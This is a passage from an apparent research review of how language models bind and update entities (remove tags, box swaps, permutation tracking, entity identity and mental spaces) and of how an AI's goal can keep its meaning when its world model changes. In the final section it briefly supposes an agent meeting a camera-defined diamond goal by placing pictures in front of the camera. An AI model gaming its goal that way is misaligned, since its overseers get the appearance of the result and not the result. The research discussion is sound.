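3. At the last token, other middle-layer heads fetch it from the box number in the question.
4. Later heads use it to attend to the word "key" and make that word more likely as the answer.

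This is the same kind of lookback that is used for people and their drinks. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) had traced a similar chain in texts that describe boxes but include no operations on them. In CodeLlama-13B, largely the same heads carry out steps 3 and 4 for objects in the description and for objects added later, and the same directions in activation space carry the order of mention for both. Steps 1 and 2 use mostly different heads for the two kinds of object.

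So the model treats an added object much like one more item in the description. The older entry for Box 1 stays in place, so a complete answer has to combine it with the new one. In texts with a single added object, CodeLlama-13B's first word was a correct object in 91% of cases, but its complete list was correct in only 19%. It usually gave either the objects from the description or the added one, rarely both.

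### A removal tag on the object

A model can't handle removal by just adding another binding, because the right answer leaves an object out. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a removal sentence. Most objects scored higher with the sentence, perhaps because it made clearer that the answer should be an object. The removed object gained the least, so it fell behind the others. It also fell behind, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question wasn't about. This suggested that the model suppresses the removed object whichever box the question is about.

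They then trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs to tell whether the object had never been in the box, was in it now, or had been removed. In "Remove the cup from Box 2", the probes could tell this at both the word "cup" and the number 2. To find out which of these the model uses, the researchers erased the probes' directions from the activations at one token in one layer. Erasing them at "cup" in the early layers made the model list the cup again along with the other objects, but erasing them at the box number did not.

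Tang and colleagues call what they erased a *remove tag*. The box number would be a better place for it than "cup", because by then the model has read which box the sentence is about. A tag at "cup" can mark the cup as removed, but it can't depend on the box, which is named later. All the removal sentences in these texts name the object before the box, so it would be useful to know whether "From Box 2, remove the cup" produces a better tag.

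For added objects, erasing the tag worked best at the box number. Moving an object seems to combine removing and adding, with a remove tag on the object and an "exists" tag at its new box. If the remove tag suppresses the object everywhere, it isn't clear why the model can still list it in its new box.

### Three errors that the tag predicts

A simplified formula shows why a tag on the object causes trouble. Suppose the score of object *o* in an answer about box *b* is

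score(o) = match(o, b) − tag(o),

where match(o, b) is high if the text says that *o* is in *b*, and tag(o) is high if any sentence removes *o*. A correct method would subtract tag(o, b) instead, which is high only if a sentence removes *o* from *b*. The two formulas disagree in cases like these:

- **Removal from the wrong box.** The ring is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the ring from Box 0. There is no ring in Box 0, so the ring in Box 3 should stay. But tag(ring) is high, so the model leaves it out.
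- **Two objects with one name.** There is a ring in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one in Box 0. The tag lowers the score of "ring" for Box 3 as well.
- **Reintroduction.** The text removes the ring from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. If the tag remains, the model leaves the ring out of Box 0.

The original boxes data can't reveal these errors because there is only one object of each kind, objects are always removed from the box they are in, and removed objects are never put back. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each case. For the texts on which a model failed, they also erased the remove tag to see how often the missing object came back.

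| Case | CodeLlama-13B: object wrongly left out | Llama-3.1-70B: object wrongly left out | CodeLlama-13B: failures fixed by erasing the tag | Llama-3.1-70B: failures fixed by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with one name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Reintroduction | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The researchers predicted these errors from the model's internals before testing for them, which makes their account much more convincing than one devised afterwards. The repairs also support it, although the figures are for whichever layer worked best.

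Some of these cases are better tests than others, though. If somebody says to remove the ring from Box 0 and the only ring is in Box 3, a sensible listener might assume the speaker got the number wrong and remove the ring from Box 3. A model that does the same hasn't clearly made a mistake. The texts with two rings don't have this problem, and the larger model still fails on them 27% of the time.

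The prediction about reintroduction fails for Llama-3.1-70B. It left the object out in about 1% of texts, and the 50% repair rate for those is based on only a few failures. The larger model must be able to override the tag when a later sentence mentions the object again. CodeLlama-13B often fails to override it, and erasing the tag fixes only a quarter of its failures, probably because the model also has to determine which operation came last.

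The two rings are the text equivalent of the two identical red balls. In the logical model, the relation *In* would contain ⟨ring₁, Box 0⟩ and ⟨ring₂, Box 3⟩, and the removal would delete only the first pair. The tag applies to everything called "ring", so removing one ring changes the model's answer about the other. Both models can distinguish the boxes, and a separation failure appears only when one of the rings is removed.

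### Swapping two boxes

A removal sentence names the object it affects, but "Swap the items of Box R and Box S" doesn't, so the model has to find out what the boxes contain before it can identify the affected objects. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied such swaps in four Gemma and Llama models in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*.

Suppose Box R contains a coin, Box S a lamp and Box T a key. Each box shares a binding ID with its object: 0 for R and the coin, 1 for S and the lamp, and 2 for T and the key. Oh and Demberg propose that a swap leaves all these IDs in place and changes only which ID the model looks up. If boxes with IDs i and j swap their contents, the rule for looking up an ID k is

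ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise.

For the swap of R and S, i = 0 and j = 1:

| Question about | Its own ID | ID to look up | Object with that ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box R | 0 | ρ(0) = 1 | lamp |
| Box S | 1 | ρ(1) = 0 | coin |
| Box T | 2 | ρ(2) = 2 | key |

The coin keeps the same ID. Only the route from the box to the object changes, and the model needs to compute that route only for the box in the question.

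To test this, Oh and Demberg copied activations between pairs of texts and recorded where this changed the answer. Information about the lamp went directly from the word "lamp" in the description to the end of the text. If the model had stored "R now has the lamp" at the boxes' names after the swap, the information would have passed through those names, but it didn't. Information about R and S did pass through the swap sentence. Copying the activations at the full stop after the swap changed the answer mainly for the box in question, while copying them at the last token had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The model seems to store the swap as it reads and apply it later.

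### The circuit and the pointer

Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads that do this. In Gemma-2-9B, they narrowed the circuit down to 38 of 672 heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still ranked the right object highest in 89% of new texts. With all its heads working, it was right every time. Random sets of 38 heads gave 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. The other models gave similar results:

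| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

A small circuit could give the right answers without following the proposed rule, so Oh and Demberg tested whether one group of heads acts as a pointer, selecting where to retrieve the answer from rather than the answer itself.

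In the original text, the answer for Box R is the lamp, which comes second in the description. In another text, with different objects and the boxes in reverse order, the answer comes first. The researchers copied only these heads' attention pattern, meaning how much each head attends to each earlier token, from the other text into the original. If the heads act as a pointer, the model should now favour the coin, which comes first in the original text but isn't the right answer to either text.

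The score for the first object rose by 6.79 in Gemma-2-9B. As a control, the researchers copied the pattern from a text with new objects in the same order, where the pointer should stay the same. The score for the new text's answer rose by only 0.26, so the heads transfer an object's position rather than the word for it.

The pointer may find its target by matching binding IDs, but this is less certain. If it does, shifting either the ID that the heads look for or the IDs at the boxes and objects should redirect attention, and shifting both should cancel out, as in Feng and Steinhardt's swaps. Oh and Demberg tested this in several models. In Gemma-2-9B, attention switched to the new target in 47% of cases after the first shift, 31% after the second and 12% after both, compared with 6% after shifts in random directions. These results fit ID matching, although even the strongest edit failed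 more than half the time. The effects were very weak in Gemma-3-12B. In the two Llama models, the two shifts did not cancel out, so these models may find the target in another way.

The main tests also use only one relevant swap. With several, the model would have to go through them backwards. Suppose R and S swap their contents, and then S and T do, so T now has the coin. The model has to start at T's ID, apply the later swap (2 becomes 1) and then the earlier one (1 becomes 0). In the wrong order, it would end up at the lamp. Oh and Demberg added a distracting second swap in one experiment and got consistent results, but the model didn't have to combine the two swaps.

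### Networks that do combine the updates

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of a hundred *permutations*, or rearrangements, of three or five objects. The models had to give the current arrangement after each permutation. Most of the experiments started from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, already trained on ordinary text.

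Many of these networks appear to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. Take three objects in the order ABC and four swaps:

1. Swap the first two places: BAC.
2. Swap the last two: BCA.
3. Swap the first two: CBA.
4. Swap the last two: CAB.

A network could work through all four arrangements in order, or it could combine the swaps in pairs. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and so do swaps 3 and 4. The network can compute both of these rules in the same layer, without first computing the arrangement after swap 2. In the next layer, it can combine them into one rule that moves the last object to the front, so ABC becomes CAB. Each further layer doubles the number of swaps that a single rule covers, so a hundred swaps need only seven layers (2⁷ = 128).

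In patching experiments, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restored the correct activations at one layer. In deeper layers, they had to restore a much longer stretch of the sequence to recover the right answer. The share of sequences whose final arrangement a linear probe could read also grew roughly exponentially with depth. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation, but they warn that the networks could show these patterns while using a more complicated method.

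Some networks seemed to take a shortcut by first working out whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible arrangements. In the example, four swaps leave only ABC, BCA and CAB. These networks then found the right one by combining the rest of the information in pairs. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a network learned. Both methods worked almost perfectly up to about the sequence length used in training and then failed abruptly, but networks without the shortcut usually did better on longer sequences.

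### What might explain the difference

These networks represent the complete, current arrangement after every action, but probes found no such representation in the language models tested on boxes.

The simplest explanation is that the two kinds of network were trained on different tasks. Li, Guo and Andreas penalised a network for any wrong arrangement at any point in a sequence, so it had to keep the whole arrangement up to date. A language model is trained to predict the next word, which rarely requires knowing the contents of seven boxes after every sentence. Nayebi's result about memory therefore gives no reason to expect a language model to keep such a record.

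The wording of the instruction also matters. "Remove the cup from Box 2" names the cup, so a model can connect the sentence to the cup without knowing what else is in the box. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models don't update as they read. In a permutation task, the objects affected by an instruction such as "swap the first two places" depend on everything that came before, so a tag on a name would be useless.

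The swaps in Oh and Demberg's texts are an intermediate case. They don't name the objects, yet the models still work out the answer at the end. A single swap requires only one change of ID, which is easy to make at that point. A long series of swaps would need far more layers unless the model combined them along the way. It would therefore be a better test of whether naming or length matters. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) makes the boxes task harder in this direction, with up to 32 operations, more operations per object and training on the contents of all the boxes. It argues that such chains are difficult for standard transformers because they require deeper computation.

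Nobody seems to have separated these explanations. This could be tested by training two copies of a language model on the same texts about boxes. One copy would have to list every box after each operation, and the other would only answer a question at the end. If the global probes worked on the first copy but not the second, the training task would be the more likely cause. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether what they found in permutation networks also applies when language models read about situations in ordinary language.

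### Writing out the steps

A language model can't alter earlier tokens, but one that reasons in writing can write an updated list of where everything is after each operation, such as "Box 0: coin. Box 1: lamp, key. Box 2: ring." The next update then starts from that list instead of the original description. The model also no longer has to fit a long chain of updates into a fixed number of layers, because every new token gives it another pass through the network.

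Tang and colleagues suggest another reason why writing out the steps helps. The removal information at the box numbers, which would let the model remove an object from just one box, became harder to read as the list of operations grew, while the cruder tag at the object's name stayed about as strong. Written steps keep the distances short, so the information at the box numbers might remain usable. Tang and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiments had the models answer immediately, so the failure rates don't show how often a model that writes out its reasoning would make the same errors.

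Writing out the steps won't necessarily prevent those errors either. Suppose Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a ring, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0. To write a correct new line, the model has to list the ring in Box 3 immediately after reading "Remove the ring". If the tag suppresses the word "ring" at that point, the model omits the ring in Box 3, and every later step starts from a line with no rings.

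## Language models: one individual under two names or in two accounts

One individual can have two names, unlike the two rings in the boxes, which shared one. In the Superman comics, for example, the reporter Clark Kent is secretly Superman. Someone who has read that Clark works at a newspaper and that Superman can fly should conclude, on learning the secret, that somebody at the newspaper can fly. This is the merger question again, with two names instead of two camera views of a red ball.

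The secret also creates a problem that doesn't arise with the red balls. Clark's colleague Lois Lane doesn't know it, so she may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is one. A reader has to combine the facts about the man but keep Lois's beliefs about Superman separate from her beliefs about Clark, because a reader who replaced the two records with one could no longer say what she believes.

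### When one name can replace the other

In the logical model, a true identity statement a = b allows *substitution*. Replacing a with b never changes whether a sentence is true, because all that matters about a name is which object it refers to. For example, if Superman is Clark Kent and Superman can fly, then Clark Kent can fly.

In some sentences, two names for the same individual are not interchangeable. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) defines a context as the words to the left and right of an expression. It calls a context *referentially opaque* if replacing the expression with another for the same thing can change the sentence's truth conditions. "Lois Lane believes ___ is a hero" is opaque because it can be true with "Superman" and false with "Clark Kent", while "___ works at a newspaper" is not opaque. Attitude verbs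 such as "believe" and "want" create opaque contexts, and counterfactuals can too.

The philosopher Gottlob Frege held that a name has a *sense* as well as a reference. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the sense as the way the name presents its object. Two names can present the same man in different ways, which is why Lois Lane would learn something from "Clark Kent is Superman" but not from "Superman is Superman".

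### One team with several names

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether models have similar activations for all mentions of one real person, place or organisation. They used about 160,000 English sentences from a dataset that labels each mention with its entity, and dropped entities with fewer than five mentions, which left about 7,800.

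Names can make this difficult in two ways. One name can fit several entities (*ambiguity*), as "Georgia" fits a country and a US state, or one entity can have several names (*variability*). Sakata and colleagues measured variability by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging over all pairs. "Obama" and "Barack Obama" differ by 7 changes out of 12 characters, or 0.58.

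The models were GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The researchers gave each model every sentence twice in a row, because a left-to-right model can use the words after a name only when the name appears again. They saved the activations at the last token of the name in the second copy and reduced them to 20 numbers.

To score an entity, they averaged its vectors and looked at the cluster around that average. *Purity* is roughly the share of the cluster that belongs to the entity, and *inverse purity* is the share of the entity's mentions that the cluster contains. Suppose Joe Biden has 16 mentions, and the cluster contains 10 mentions, 8 of them his. Purity is 0.8, inverse purity is 0.5, and the combined score, F1, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

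The reduction to 20 numbers matters because random vectors get nearly perfect scores when they have enough dimensions. The average of five random vectors contains a fifth of each of them. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so if all have length 1, the squared distance from the average is about 0.8 for those five and 1.2 for any other vector. The five therefore look like a tight cluster although they have nothing in common. With few dimensions, random vectors scored almost zero.

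The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) summarised over all difficulty levels. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one groups the data by name and the other by entity.

| | Ambiguous names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, best layer of each | 0.8–0.9 | 0.66–0.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

At layer 0, the model has only the name, so the two Georgias are mixed together. By layer 8 of 32, it has used the rest of the sentence to separate them. For entities with several names, the scores fall again in later layers, perhaps because those layers are predicting the next word. The models also do worse when the names have almost nothing in common. For example, Llama-2-7B scored only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which is also known as "Taugrés".

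These scores probably overstate how well the models identify individuals. The researchers shortened the vectors with linear discriminant analysis, which chooses directions that separate the labelled entities, so the scores partly reflect what a trained probe can extract. The baselines did much worse, but none of them had access to the rest of the sentence. Sentences that mention a basketball team tend to be about basketball, so a vector for the topic alone would put many of them together. An average of the vectors for the other words in each sentence would have been a fairer baseline.

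Sakata and colleagues also tested what the models do with this information. They copied the activations for a name such as "San Diego" into the place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", with San Diego and San Francisco as the options. Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better on entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18.

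They also asked Llama-2-7B where organisations have their headquarters and when they were founded, using each of an organisation's names in turn. The most common answer made up 71% of the answers on average for 20 organisations that each have similar names, and 39% for 20 that each have very different names. A model that kept a single record of each organisation would give the same answer under every name. But some of the names may be rare, in which case the differing answers might be guesses rather than evidence of a second record.

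A model that gave every mention of an entity exactly the same vector would get a perfect clustering score, but it would lose the difference between the names "Clark Kent" and "Superman", which matters in sentences about Lois's beliefs.

### She wants to meet the first person in space

Wu and colleagues tested whether two models of the time, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, represent blocked substitution. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in how they refer to something:

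- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not equivalent, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space.
- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent.

The researchers kept only identities that the model could complete when prompted. They then trained a probe to tell from two sentences' vectors whether the sentences were equivalent. The probe was right every time, but it could have done this just by detecting a verb like "wants".

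To prevent this, Wu and colleagues joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", so that every sentence contained both kinds of verb. They then changed the wording in only one of the clauses. The probe's accuracy fell to about chance, 50.4% on GPT-2-XL and 51.0% on BERT. In a comparison without a probe, the vectors for equivalent sentences were not significantly more alike than those for non-equivalent sentences.

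The models may still have had the information. The probe had to identify the changed clause and the verb governing it from one vector per sentence, and a different probe might have succeeded. Wu and colleagues also point out that people without training would probably call many of the opaque pairs equivalent.

They also trained small networks on an invented language of true-or-false formulas. When every expression always had the same meaning, a probe on a GPT-2-style network recognised equivalent formulas 98.8% of the time. When a negation could change what symbols meant elsewhere in the formula, the rate fell to 79.9%. The network could still learn meanings that depended on context, but it learned them less well.

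There seems to be no repeat of the Gagarin test on current models, although one may exist. The nearest results are mostly a few years old. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) used sentences such as "Lois believes that the reporter at the next desk can fly". This sentence is false if the description is part of her belief, but true if the speaker is only using it to pick out the man, because he is Superman and she believes that Superman can fly. Philosophers call the second reading *de re*. Models of the time could not reliably choose the right reading, and had particular trouble with de re cases. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) reports that models usually drew the wrong inferences from sentences about knowledge and belief.

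*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tests a different skill, using phrases that describe people by their relations to others. Models were 15.2% worse at finding the person a phrase refers to than at translating the phrase into another form, while people were 11.7% better at finding the person. A model can evidently handle a description well as language and still have trouble identifying the individual.

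### The hat that Mary didn't find

A language model can also make the opposite mistake and refer to an individual that the text never introduced, such as the car in Karttunen's "I don't have a car". Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this mistake in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*. One of their texts reads "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." A model should then assign a higher probability to "The shirt is blue" than to "The hat is blue".

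People nearly always chose the right continuation. The models usually did better than chance but were far from perfect. Each text came in four versions, made by swapping the nouns and the order of the two clauses. GPT-3 got all four right only slightly more than half the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. It had therefore learned something, but small changes in wording could still make it fail. The smallest GPT-2 often ignored the text, preferring the same noun in all four versions in 52.3% of cases.

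The two largest models also wrote their own continuations, starting with "The". More than 20% of these referred back to something the text hadn't introduced. After a text in which Chris knitted a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote "The bag is not stuffed."

Later models do better on the basic contrast. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and two OpenAI models by comparing the probability of "The dog is very cute" after different texts. All the models strongly preferred a text that introduces one dog to a text that introduces none.

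The models did much worse with "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too." This sentence introduces two dogs, so it is odd to follow it with "the dog," but the models often failed to treat the resulting text as worse than one with a single dog. Zhu and Frank considered that the models might not have learned that "the dog" requires a single dog, or might not register that the second "a dog" introduces another one. A second experiment pointed to the latter explanation, because the difficulty depended on whether the text made explicit that the dogs were distinct. As in the failure with two rings, the models wrongly merged two individuals that share a noun.

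*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested more complex sentences. After "Every farmer worked in the field", the "he" in "He dreamed of the harvest" has no particular farmer to refer to. On a measure based on this restriction, versions of Llama 3 with up to 8 billion parameters were right about 75% of the time, while people were nearly always right. But after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", people were more willing than the models to accept a new sentence about "he", contrary to linguistic theory, so a model can differ from people by following the theory more closely than they do.

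None of these models is among the strongest of 2026. The method requires the probability a model assigns to text the researcher supplies, and OpenAI's interface didn't provide this for its newer models. Results for older models may therefore be weak evidence about current ones.

### A cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting

Paintings, dreams and memories, like Lois's beliefs, are accounts of the world that can give an object properties it doesn't have now. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how models keep such accounts separate. One of their texts describes a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, and mentions the cup again at the end.

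Other texts replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility or somebody's report. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such accounts *mental spaces* and held that people build them all in the same way. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these accounts separately because they permit different inferences. The main experiments used three small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

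At the final "cup" in Qwen, linear probes could read the real colour 96% of the time and the painted one 94% of the time, where guessing among four colours gives 25%. This is weak evidence that the model links the colours to the cup, because when the text also described a second object, the probes could read that object's colours at "cup" almost as well. Accuracy was only 7 percentage points higher for the cup's own colours in Qwen and 9 in Pythia, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model fetches the right value from the earlier text when the value is needed, similar to the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found for characters' beliefs.

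The more interesting question is how the model selects which account to read. Steele and colleagues looked for a subspace that controls this, using distributed alignment search. They replaced the component of the activations in that subspace with the component from another text, and recorded how often the answer changed to the colour in the alternative account. These are the results for Qwen:

| Edit | Answers that changed |
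|---|---|
| One random direction | 58% |
| One direction, from average differences | 58% |
| One learned direction | 88% |
| Two learned directions | 97% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

A random direction worked 58% of the time, so only success above that rate counts as evidence. The difference between averages (second row) did no better than a random direction here, although it had worked for Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs.

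An edit could succeed by carrying over a colour instead of a choice of account. To test this, Steele and colleagues took the edit from a second text whose painted cup had a different colour, say red. The model would answer "red" if the edit carried over the colour, and "green", the painted cup's colour in the original text, if it carried over the choice of the painting. The model mostly gave the original text's colour, and it gave the second text's colour at a rate of at most 0.13.

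### One switch for many accounts

Steele and colleagues then trained a subspace on one type of account and applied it to the others without any changes. For example, a subspace trained on "If things were different, the cup would be green" also changed answers about what Alice believes. They scored this with an index:

index = (other types − random) / (same type − random),

where each term is the share of answers that changed. If the subspace works on 100% of texts of its own type and 83% of the others, and a random subspace works on 37%, the index is 0.46 / 0.63 = 0.73.

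| Model | Same type | Other types | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.7 as the threshold for a shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, though single runs of Qwen and Falcon3 fell slightly below it. A subspace trained on the past even worked for the future in 81–90% of cases.

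This is good evidence that the models reuse one mechanism for several types of account. However, each of these texts contrasts reality with only one alternative, so a switch with two positions, "reality" and "the other account", would be enough to handle them. If a text described a painting of the cup, Alice's belief about the cup and Bob's belief about the cup, the model would need to select among several accounts. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two such alternatives have separate switches.

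They did find separate switches for Alice's present belief and her past belief. An edit that controlled one had no effect on the other. At the colour words, however, the edits transferred almost completely. So the models seem to store colours in the same format for both beliefs, but select the colour for each belief separately. Even capable models had trouble separating what Alice believes from what she *might* believe, and often gave her actual belief for both.

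A further result complicates the idea that a model keeps a single record for the cup. Qwen was given a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. One edit always changed the colour Qwen reported but never changed who it said would get the object. Another always changed who would get the object but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. If an edit changed the model's record of the cup's colour, both answers should change together. The result was less clear in Falcon3, where the first edit also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all.

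Subspaces transferred between beliefs and hypotheticals about as well as between other types of account, so belief wasn't set apart. This doesn't mean that the models ignore referential opacity, because the cup is always called "the cup", and no text gives one object two names and then asks what somebody believes under each. One set of texts did link an actor to a character, which is closer to Clark Kent and Superman, but Steele and colleagues used it only to check that a probe could read both colours. They didn't test substitution of one name for the other.

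Most of the evidence also comes from models with about 3 billion parameters and from short template sentences. The researchers varied the order, wording and objects, and some later experiments used models with up to 24 billion parameters, but nobody has tested the mechanism on natural text. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered questions about eight objects in two accounts without confusing them, but the researchers could not access those models' activations.

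### Two individuals who turn out to be one

None of these studies examines what happens to a model's states for two individuals after the model is told that they are the same. No such experiment seems to have been published, nor one in which a single individual turns out to be two, though both may exist.

In the nearest practical case, the merging happens outside the network. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long videos, has a language model go through a screenplay's characters and merge names that belong to one person. The model is instructed to merge "Alex" with "Alex Morgan" unless the descriptions clearly differ. This produces a cleaner list of names, but it doesn't show whether the model would combine two of its own internal states while reading the story.

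A simple text could test that:

*The reporter has the key. The pilot has the ticket. The guard has the map. The reporter is the pilot. What does the pilot have?*

The answer is the key and the ticket. A left-to-right model can't go back and give the reporter and the pilot the same ordering ID. It could store the fact that they are the same person at the fourth sentence and use it to answer the question, much as models seem to handle swaps. But a swap only requires the model to look up one ID instead of another, while here it has to look up both, which may be hard. CodeLlama-13B rarely managed to combine a box's original contents with an added object, and a model with the same weakness would probably answer only "the ticket".

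Researchers could then replace the activations at "The reporter is the pilot" with those from a text that says "The reporter is the guard". If the model uses that sentence to decide which facts to combine, it should now treat the guard, rather than the pilot, as having the key. A version with "The reporter is not the pilot" would test whether the model is just reacting to "reporter" and "pilot" appearing together.

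Splitting one individual into two could be easier for a language model than for a system that overwrites its records. Suppose a story says that the reporter has a key and later that the reporter has a ticket, and then reveals that there were two reporters. The model still has both sentences, so it can assign the key and the ticket to different people if it registers that there are two. The result with John's and Mark's dogs suggests that models can fail to register this.

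The test should also include someone who doesn't know all the facts. If Lois has read the first three sentences but not the fourth, she thinks that the pilot has only the ticket. A model that answers "the key and the ticket" to both "What does the pilot have?" and "What does Lois think the pilot has?" has combined the facts correctly but failed to track her beliefs.

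## Goals about an object when the agent's model of the world is replaced

In the cases so far, new information changed what a network had stored about an object, but not the kinds of thing it represented. An agent could also adopt a new model of the world with different basic parts. Suppose a gardener gives an agent the goal of keeping one particular rose alive. The agent's model contains roses, pots and slugs, so the goal refers to an item in the model. Later the agent switches to a model that predicts better but describes only molecules. To keep pursuing the goal, the agent has to work out which state in the new model corresponds to the rose.

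This is mostly a thought experiment about how an AI system's goal could keep its meaning while the system learns.

### Diamonds in a world without carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* starts with a goal that seems easier to define. (An *ontology* is the set of basic things in a model.) It imagines a program with unlimited computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, meaning carbon atoms that each share bonds with four other carbon atoms. There are two obstacles:

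- **Unknown substrate.** People may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else.
- **Unknown representation.** People may know exactly what diamond is and still not know how the agent's model encodes it.

Probes and patching partly solve the problem of not knowing how an agent represents an object. For example, researchers could redirect a maze agent once they had found the channels that track cheese. If the agent's model of the world were replaced, they would have to search again.

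Defining the goal by what the agent's camera shows would let the same goal be used with any model, since the camera stays the same, but the agent could then succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

Another approach is to fix the format of the model. Arbital's example is an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physics described them around 1900. Its model labels every carbon atom with a 6 and lists the atoms it bonds to, so a short program can count the 6s that have exactly four 6s on their list. The agent then finds evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. Because it can't adopt a quantum model, its best remaining hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the camera. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imagined simulation, and it isn't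 clear what it would do in ours as a result.

Using today's physics instead only postpones the problem, because physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century. According to Arbital, the problem will probably arise well before an agent discovers new physics, since the agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Common sense suggests that when the agent learns about nuclei, "carbon atom" in its goal should come to mean an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and describes finding a general formula for it as an open problem. Rebinding also has to settle cases that the old goal didn't cover, such as whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the atomic model had only one kind of carbon.

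The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in the new model. If the old model defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, the agent would have the same problem finding them.

A more promising idea is for the agent to search each new model for the object's structure, which for diamond would be units that each bond to four similar units in a tetrahedron. The agent could also search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It could repeat either search whenever its model changes, but both searches require a model that programmers know how to read, and both may return several matches.

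A commenter on the article argues that the problem arises only because of the example chosen. Diamond seems so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, which everyone agrees would fail for a complicated goal. An agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same learning process to find diamonds in its new model. This objection is stronger for current systems, which learn their own representations and often receive their goals in ordinary language. But it assumes that the learning process will carry the goal over correctly, and it offers no way to check.

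Diamond is also a kind of material, so any piece of it can satisfy a goal about diamond. The gardener's goal is about one particular rose, and a search that found a different rose with the same structure would have failed.

### Matching two models by how they behave

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a formula for rebinding in very small models. The old and new models each have a finite number of states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

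A map φ assigns to each new state a probability for every old state. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. Another map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc therefore looks for the maps that minimise

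Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. A perfect match scores 0.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best result from ten runs of a computer search, which found several local optima. The last row is an added example with another goal.

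| New place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old place | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
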